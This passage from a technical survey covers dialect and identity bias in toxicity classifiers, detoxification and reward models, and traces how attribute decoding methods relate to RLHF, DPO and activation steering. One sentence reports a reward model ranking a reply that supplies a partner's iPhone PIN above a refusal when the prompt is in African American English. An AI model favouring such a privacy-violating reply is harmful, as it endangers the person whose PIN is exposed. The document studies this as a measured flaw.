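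"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" examines two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, using a program that estimates from a tweet's vocabulary how likely it is to be in African American English (AAE). In one collection, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9% of the inoffensive tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE). Its overall accuracy was still higher for AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because so many of the AAE tweets were labelled "offensive".

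The 46% may be too low, because its calculation assumes that the crowdworkers' labels are correct. But the collection began with a search for terms from a list of hate speech, so its AAE tweets are not typical. In a broader set of 56 million tweets, the classifier was still about twice as likely to label an AAE tweet offensive. Sap and colleagues also ran it on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, a test that did not rely on the dialect estimate. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive as those by white authors. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group.

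Mentions of minority groups cause classifier errors even when every training label is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that Jigsaw had used to train toxicity classifiers. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so by Bayes' rule more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss by treating the word as a sign of toxicity, and early versions of these classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers called "Some people are gay" toxic but accepted "Some people are straight".

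### Testing steered models on matched tweets

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested whether steering passes these errors on. It applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generated ten texts and returned the one that PPLM's classifier scored as least toxic. All four used training data from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) had labeled identity references in such comments so that researchers could measure this kind of bias in classifiers.

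Xu and colleagues tested the models on AAE tweets, each paired with a human-written WAE version of the same content. They added 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention a minority identity with words such as "Muslim". They measured each steered model's perplexity on these texts, not on text the model generated.

Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on harmless ones. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE) and 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English (AAE) as on WAE. With GeDi at the highest control strength ω tested, it was nearly 400 times as high on AAE as on WAE.

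Perplexity is a geometric mean, so a few tokens with near-zero probability can produce a ratio of 400 even if most words of AAE became far less than 400 times less likely. If steering divides the probability of one token in a ten-token tweet by 10¹⁴, the tweet's perplexity rises 25-fold even though the other nine tokens are unaffected. Because of this sensitivity, GeDi's usual strength of ω = 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues set ω to 0.3 when comparing methods. Their comparison therefore tests a far weaker version of GeDi than its creators recommend.

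The second test used human readers. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts and generated 30 more tokens for each. Three crowdworkers per example compared a steered continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They found less toxicity with every method, but usually at a cost in quality:

- More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's.
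- Every method except DAPT received lower ratings than GPT-2 for fluency.
- Ratings for topic, fluency and style were all lower after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts, with the largest drop for topic.
- Annotators preferred GeDi's text on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts.

After one AAE prompt about a man disrespecting a woman, GeDi produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

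The test was small. Each comparison used one steering method chosen at random, so if each prompt appeared only once, each method was tested on about a dozen prompts per dialect. The consistent direction of the results across methods is better evidence than any single difference between methods.

The cause is also less certain than the effect. Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels, but all the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets. AAE tweets probably differ more from those comments than WAE tweets do, so a model adapted to the comments could get worse at AAE even if every label were correct. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would have distinguished the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues left better labels and debiasing to future work.

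### Filtered training data and social groups

Welbl and colleagues compared groups using models they trained from scratch on web text filtered with Perspective API, so their evidence doesn't depend on adapting a model to online comments. The comparison tests the effect of filtering with Perspective API, but not a decoding method.

The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. It also raised the loss more for Wikipedia sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans.

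Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that filtering simply does most damage to text that a model already predicts poorly.

For dialect, it is harder to rule out that the harm came from having less training data, regardless of which documents were removed. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, and filtering widened the gap. AAE made up only about 0.07% of the documents in the original training data, so any reduction in data may especially harm performance on it. A control model trained after randomly removing the same number of documents would help settle this, but Welbl and colleagues do not report one.

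They also examined the outputs that Perspective API still flagged with scores above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of these texts for the unfiltered model and 30.2% for the most strictly filtered one. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

The share of flagged texts containing "gay" could have increased even if the filtered model did not write the word more often. Suppose the unfiltered model produces 1,000 flagged texts, 41 of which contain the word. If filtering prevents 90% of the others and none of the 41, the share rises from 4.1% to about 30%. Filtering may therefore have removed mainly swearing and plain insults and left the texts that the classifier flags because of an identity term.

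Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in each dialect as prompts and had both Perspective API and human raters judge the continuations. The human ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, from 100 texts per cell:

| Measure and model | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, strictly filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human rating, unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
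| Human rating, strictly filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective API rated continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic with both models, but human raters found no clear difference. The human averages have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest real difference could have gone undetected. Still, a developer relying on Perspective API alone would conclude that the model needs further detoxification for AAE prompts, and would risk making it even worse at handling the dialect.

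### Why a low loss cannot prove a low bias

A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias. But a filter can make some texts much rarer while barely raising the loss per token, so a small gap is poor evidence of fairness. Welbl and colleagues derive the limit on the rise in loss as follows.

Suppose a filter accepts text x with probability c(x), which is never below a minimum ε. The filtered model then produces x with probability

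P′(x) = P(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over all the model's texts. Z cannot exceed 1 and c(x) is at least ε, so P′(x) is at least ε · P(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is 0.014, or a 1.4% rise in perplexity. A filter can stay within that limit and still be severely biased. Suppose half of a model's texts mention women, and the filter wrongly rejects three-quarters of those and accepts everything else. Z is 0.625, and the share of texts that mention women falls from 50% to 20%. Yet the loss on those texts rises by only 0.009 per token, because the filter makes one decision per text and the effect is averaged over 100 tokens.

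Welbl and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of four texts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 across the gender and ethnic groups they tested. These limits are small and similar, but a heavily biased filter would also have small limits.

Methods that steer every token can raise the loss much further. If a method halves the probability of each token in an AAE text, it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss per token, however long the text is. Perplexity can therefore detect bias in GeDi that it would miss in a filter. Xu and colleagues reported no perplexity for their filter because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, and only their human evaluation could show its effects.

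Filtering the training data can hide bias in the same way. If a new model learned perfectly from a filtered model's output, it would reproduce the filtered model's distribution, with the same missing texts and the same small increase in loss.

### Better labels and balanced data

Since crowdworkers' unfamiliarity with AAE is one source of the problem, Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets and gave some workers either the tweet's likely dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. Ratings of whether the tweet offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they considered race, but did not change significantly when they saw only the dialect.

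Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced. The experiment also did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so it does not show how much a steering method would gain from them.

To rebalance the training data for identity terms, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. This made comments with words such as "gay" toxic about as often as other comments of the same length. They tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences built by inserting different identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything".

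The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. On the template sentences, it rose from 0.952 to 0.960, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about a sixth. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. On ordinary comments, AUC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

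The remedy took little effort but helped only modestly, and it would be difficult to repeat for dialect. Encyclopedia articles contain plenty of harmless sentences about gay people but presumably very few in African American English (AAE). Garg and colleagues instead tried to keep a classifier's prediction the same when only the identity term changes, for example by hiding such terms from the classifier. This approach also addresses mentions of groups rather than the way people write.

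In 2021, Xu and colleagues judged the best debiasing methods still far from perfect. A 2026 survey by Dan and colleagues describes newer filters designed to spare dialects and marginalized speech, but it still lists the suppression of legitimate dialect and identity-related expression among the field's persistent problems.

### Dialect bias in training data and reward models

Current chat models seldom use a small toxicity classifier at every token, but similar judgments affect them earlier, when developers select training data and train reward models on human preferences.

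*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automatic filters of the kind developers use to select web text by language, quality or toxicity. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE than WAE. AAE was already scarce, at 0.007% of documents in one large open corpus and 0.18% in another with lighter filtering. However, the classifier used to sort texts by dialect was unreliable. Annotators checked documents from a third corpus that it had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, and found AAE features in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Some of the filters' apparent bias against AAE may therefore come from correctly removing junk text.

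The main evidence on reward models comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. It compared their rankings on the original English with their rankings after a rule-based program had translated the prompts and responses into AAE. The models ranked the better response first less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model ranked a refusal first when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but ranked a reply that supplied a number first when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

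All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English responses, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chat model trained to maximize these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in standard English.

The preference was much less consistent for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and their standard English equivalents, six models gave significantly higher scores to standard English, nine to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. The program's translations may therefore have lost points partly because they sounded unnatural. In earlier work, AAE speakers had rated the output of one of its two translation steps only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written test is also limited because it consisted mostly of tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. Mire and colleagues show clearly that reward models perform worse on translated AAE, but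 their evidence of a general bias against the dialect is weaker.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems in both dialects. Eight showed a significant difference, but the direction depended on the task. On average, they gave higher scores with standard English for problems about algorithms and with AAE for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because Yang changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, which provides little evidence about whether the models would prefer an answer in AAE.

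### Behavior of newer language models

Yang found a more uniform gap in the language models themselves. All nine pretrained models tested, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, had a higher loss on AAE versions of the problems, by an average of 0.56 per token, equivalent to a perplexity about 75% higher. These models had not yet gone through safety training, so detoxification during that stage cannot be the cause. Filters on their pretraining data and the scarcity of AAE on the web could both have contributed.

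Tests also find bias against African American English (AAE) in instruction-tuned models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters generally preferred standard English continuations even after AAE text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

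*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) examined which stereotypical traits language models associate with tweets that express the same intent in the two dialects. The bias was stronger when a model judged both versions together, and stronger still when the prompt named the dialects. It remained pronounced after safety-oriented fine-tuning.

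Safety training doesn't always make a model more restrictive toward African American English (AAE). *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models and found that they refused more often when told the user was Black. When the instruction was written in AAE, they almost never refused, but they produced more negative text on sensitive topics.

The bias in these models therefore resembles what Xu and colleagues found in 2021, but its link to toxicity labels is less direct. Most newer studies test finished models and don't compare otherwise identical versions trained with and without the suspect labels or filters.

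Steering can also counter the bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* averages the difference between a model's hidden states for AAE and standard English versions of the same text over 7,000 pairs. During generation, it adds a multiple of this average to the hidden states in four layers. Like PPLM, the method shifts activations, but it needs no gradients during generation. It moved the models toward continuing in the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives tested: prompting, fine-tuning and a decoding method that gives more weight to the context.

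Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English (AAE) rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A model that understands AAE well but replies in standard English may suit some of them better than one that imitates their dialect.

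## What later alignment methods took from this work

Four parts of attribute decoding recur in later methods for making language models helpful and harmless: the target distribution, the difference between two models' logits, the classifier for unfinished text, and the shift in hidden activations. Some later researchers built directly on the decoders, while others arrived at the same mathematics from reinforcement learning.

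### The same target, reached by training

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model to score well on a reward model. They added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, and with this penalty the ideal result of RLHF has the same form as the distribution that attribute decoders try to sample from.

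Let p be the base model, π the tuned model, r(x) the reward for text x and β the weight of the penalty. Training maximizes

J(π) = average of r(x) over texts from π − β · KL(π, p)

To find the best π, define

π\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, the terms with log p(x) cancel, leaving

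J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

If the reward is log P(a|x), the log of an attribute classifier's probability, and β = 1, then exp(r(x)) is P(a|x), Z is P(a), and π\* is P(x|a). Other values of β raise the classifier's probability to the power 1/β, so a smaller β means stronger control.

The three continuations of "The film was" show the trade-off at β = 1:

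| Model | Average reward | KL divergence from base | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.60 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Conditioned on a positive text | −0.84 | 0.37 | −1.20 |
| Always "wonderful" | −0.11 | 2.30 | −2.41 |

Always choosing "wonderful" earns the highest reward, but the penalty outweighs it. The conditioned model achieves the maximum reward minus penalty, which is log P(a), where P(a) = 0.30.

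In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explicitly connect this result to attribute decoding. They point out that without the penalty, the best model would generate only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also separate the choice of target from the method used to approximate it. RLHF changes the model's weights, while rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM work during generation. A toxicity classifier that is biased against a dialect therefore distorts the target in either case.

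The shared target does not mean that RLHF was derived from PPLM. Ziegler and colleagues published their method in the same year as PPLM, and Korbak and colleagues trace the KL penalty to work from 2017. The proof describes an ideal optimum that training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set limit.

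Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already trained a model toward an explicit target of this kind. Their method can also control how often a feature appears across all outputs, such as having half of the texts mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet the requirement, it aims for the one closest to the base model. If 20% of the base model's texts mention a female character, multiplying the probability of those texts by 4 and rescaling gives exactly 50%. Sampling from such a target with MCMC can be very slow, so Khalifa and colleagues train a model to imitate the target. They note that PPLM's KL penalty was not enough to keep the text fluent, and that PPLM also needed reranking, early stopping and mixing with the original distribution.

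### Quark: training detoxification into the weights

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied reward-based training to the detoxification test that DExperts had used. Lu was also a co-author of DExperts. Quark repeats three steps:

1. GPT-2 Large continues a set of training prompts, and Perspective API scores the results.
2. The program sorts all continuations collected so far into five equal groups by toxicity and gives each group its own label token.
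3. The model trains to predict each continuation from its prompt and label, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original.

To generate text, the program gives the model the label of the least toxic group, so decoding needs no second model. The labels work like CTRL's control codes, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues name as an inspiration.

Quark's toxicity probability was 0.035, compared with 0.044 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.128 for DExperts. However, Quark was trained on scores from Perspective API, the same tool used to measure toxicity, and the DExperts figure came from the earlier paper. Human readers saw a smaller difference, judging Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. Against both DAPT and PPO, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%.

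The fluency figures are misleading too, because the copied ones are evidently on a different scale. The Quark paper lists unsteered GPT-2 at a perplexity of 11.3, while Liu and colleagues had measured 25.5. Relative to the baseline in each paper, perplexity rose by about 10% with Quark (to 12.5) and 27% with DExperts (to 32.4).

Learning from texts of every quality seems to do more to keep Quark's text varied than the KL penalty does. Training only on the least toxic group lowered toxicity probability to 0.014, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43, much like the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. Removing the KL penalty had little effect. Toxicity probability went from 0.035 to 0.031, and perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

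### Differences between two models' predictions

Contrastive decoding keeps the subtraction in DExperts but needs no labelled text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, call DExperts the closest work to theirs. They replace its toxic anti-expert with a small, ready-made model from the same family as the large one, for example a 125-million-parameter version of OPT (a family of open models from Meta) alongside the 13-billion-parameter version. Small models are more prone to repetition and to drifting off topic, so the decoder searches for text with a high value of

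log P(text | large model) − log P(text | small model)

This score alone would favor nonsense. In one example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's estimate was about 37,000 times lower, so the token scored better than any sensible word. The decoder therefore chooses only among tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Perplexity rose to about 200,000 without this cut-off. When it was used, raters judged the text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. The method did not suit summarization, where even the small model's most probable output is usually good.

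Proxy-tuning returns to the DExperts rule itself, with instruction following in place of a single attribute. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, state that the method builds on DExperts, which has the same first author. They take a small chat model as the expert and the same model before chat training as the anti-expert, then add the difference in their logits to those of a larger base model. With models from Meta's Llama 2 family, this closed 88% of the average gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its own chat version:

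| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B with proxy-tuning | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic problems, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Hateful prompts, toxic output | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

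The small chat model alone would have closed about 76% of the same gap, compared with 88% for proxy-tuning. The large model's contribution is clearest in arithmetic, where proxy-tuning raised accuracy from the small model's 23% to 32%. That was still far below the 52% of the fully trained large chat model. On one of two programming tests, a 70B model steered by a 7B code model did slightly worse than the code model alone (50.6% against 53.6%).

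DPO uses a similar difference as a training signal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF optimum and solve it for the reward:

r(x) = β log( π(x) / p(x) ) + β log Z

The normalizing constant Z is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. The tuned model's probabilities therefore define a reward, and training can use people's preferences without a separate reward model. Suppose β = 0.1, and tuning has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which gives a predicted 53% chance that a person would choose the preferred response. DPO adjusts the weights to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made.

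The formula also gives another interpretation of proxy-tuning, in which the log-ratio of the small tuned model to the small untuned one acts as a reward. Adding this log-ratio to the large model's log-probabilities gives the corresponding optimum for the large model. This is exact for complete texts, but proxy-tuning, like DExperts, applies the ratio one token at a time and rescales after each, so its distribution over texts can differ. The connection is mathematical rather than historical, as Rafailov and colleagues do not mention the attribute decoders in their review of related work. They did test sentiment control, as the earlier decoding papers had, and report that DPO performed better than RLHF with PPO.

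### From attribute classifiers to value functions

FUDGE's classifier for unfinished text resembles the value function in RE-Control, except that the value function predicts a reward instead of an attribute. Two decoders had already replaced the attribute with a reward in 2023.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, place their method, RAD, in the same line of work as GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. Its reward model is a small GPT-2 trained to predict a text's final score from every prefix, with more weight on longer prefixes. The reward model stores its computations for earlier tokens, so scoring a candidate requires processing only one new token. RAD scores the 20 or 50 most probable candidates and multiplies each one's probability by exp(s · reward), where s is the control strength. At s = 100, an increase in reward from 0.98 to 0.99 multiplies a token's probability by 2.7.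 The same increase would raise the token's probability by only 1% in FUDGE, which multiplies by the predicted probability of the attribute.

When Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' output with the 2023 version of Perspective API, DExperts' toxicity probability fell from 0.128 to 0.021, and the unsteered model's fell from 0.520 to 0.257. RAD scored 0.005 at s = 100 with 20 candidates. They kept the old scores for Quark and PPO, which had been trained on the earlier version of the API, so those two cannot be ranked against the others. RAD's advantage in fluency is also uncertain, because its perplexity of 13.7 is compared with the older figure of 32.4 for DExperts, and limiting the choice to 20 tokens lowers perplexity even without steering.

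RAD was less effective on a larger model. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a steering strength of 100 lowered toxicity probability from 0.215 to 0.081. A strength of 500 lowered it to 0.019 but raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model gave distorted scores because it and LLaMA divide text into tokens differently.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, made the link to reinforcement learning formal. Their value function V is the average reward that the base model would earn by continuing from a prefix. They prove that the best rule for a token-by-token version of the RLHF objective is

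π(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · exp( λ · V(prefix and token) )

where λ is the control strength. They also prove that FUDGE's training procedure can learn V if the training texts come from the base model, and they name one version of their method CD-FUDGE. Another version, CD-Q, trains each prediction to match the average of the predictions one token later. NADO's consistency condition expresses the same relation for probabilities of success.

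This rule does not generally sample from P(x|a), even with perfect predictions. Suppose the reward is log P(a|x) and λ = 1. After token A, half of the base model's continuations have a 0.9 chance of having the attribute and half have a 0.1 chance, while after token B every continuation has a 0.4 chance. Exact conditioning uses the average chance, so it favors A (0.5) over B (0.4). The value function averages the logarithms, which gives A a factor of 0.3 and B a factor of 0.4, so the rule favors B. Exact conditioning accounts for later steering, which can avoid A's low-chance continuations.

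Mudgal and colleagues also describe a compromise between steering each token and reranking complete responses. The decoder draws several short blocks of text, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from there. In their tests, this method needed up to ten times fewer samples to match the reward from reranking complete responses. The user also waits for only one block before text begins to appear.

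### Fixed steering vectors

PPLM uses gradients to compute a new change to the activations for every token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) instead uses a fixed vector computed without gradients. The method, ActAdd, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to that layer's input.

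ActAdd adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which takes almost no computation and requires no labelled dataset or attribute classifier. The disadvantage is that the vector, unlike PPLM's updates, does not change with the text generated so far.

Like the older methods, ActAdd was tested on controlling toxicity and sentiment, but in OPT models. It draws less on PPLM than the similar tests might suggest. ActAdd works best in the middle layers, which according to the paper was expected from studies published in 2022 and 2023, whereas PPLM changes the stored keys and values in all layers.

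Later research extended activation steering to other kinds of models and behavior. *SteerVLM* (2025) applies it to models that process both images and text. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites work on following instructions, controlling several behaviors at once, and dynamic vectors that adapt to the meaning of the input. Dynamic vectors restore some of PPLM's flexibility. This line of work also includes steering vectors that made models more likely to continue in African American English.

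### Why trained-in behavior largely replaced attribute decoders

Unlike GPT-2, a model trained to follow instructions can take the desired tone or topic from the prompt. After such training, the 7B Llama 2 chat model produced no toxic output on the hateful prompts, so adding a toxicity decoder would have removed nothing in this test. The chat model also answered questions and solved arithmetic problems far better than the 70B base model.

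Prompts do not give better control over every attribute, though. In Lorandi and Belz's comparison, GeDi produced the intended topic far more often than Llama 2 70B Chat did from written instructions. The advantage of instruction following is that users can ask for attributes that nobody has trained a classifier to recognize.

Cost also favors training, but less than the experiments with GPT-2 suggest. Deng and Raffel estimated how much computation each method needs per token, relative to the base model alone:

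| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behavior | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| PPLM, one update per token | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The LLaMA estimates are optimistic for DExperts because they assume GPT-2 experts, whose vocabulary does not match LLaMA's. With two 7B LLaMA models instead, the same calculation gives about 1.20. PPLM also needs more computation than estimated, since it normally uses 3 to 10 updates per token. The estimates also leave out memory, and RAD's stored computations for each candidate take up memory that a server could use for other requests.

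Even where the extra computation is small, a company that serves many users must repeat it for every token, while it trains the model only once. Mudgal and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. Methods that change the weights are efficient during generation but offer little flexibility after training, whereas a separate scorer lets a developer change the reward without retraining.

Outside users face another obstacle, because an API may return too few of the base model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues received 100 probabilities per step when they steered GPT-3, but Liu, Han and colleagues received only five for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 API also could not continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only one-token answers. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, proxy-tuning raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Such restrictions explain why outside users could not apply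 decoders to the strongest models, but not why developers with full access chose training.

For developers, a more important reason may be that the goals changed. Toxicity and sentiment have large labelled datasets, and each has a fairly clear opposite from which to build an anti-expert. Helpfulness is harder to label, since a good answer to one question may be useless for another. People can still compare two answers to the same question, and Rafailov and colleagues note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The comparisons are noisy (Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two major RLHF projects), but a reward model can learn from many of them. The same reward model could also guide a decoder, so the change in goals explains the decline of attribute classifiers better than the decline of decoding-time control in general.

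### Recent uses of steering during decoding

Research from 2025 and 2026 still uses decoding-time steering, often where retraining is impractical or users have different requirements. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* applies the DExperts rule to models whose training data includes the outcomes they are supposed to forecast. Researchers face this problem when they test a forecasting method on past data, and retraining a large model for each cut-off date would be very expensive. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, because the right level varies between students.

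*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) aims to simulate reinforcement learning for agents built on black-box models, whose weights are unavailable to the user. It proves that KL-regularized reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference have the same optimum, and credits the discussion by Korbak and colleagues.
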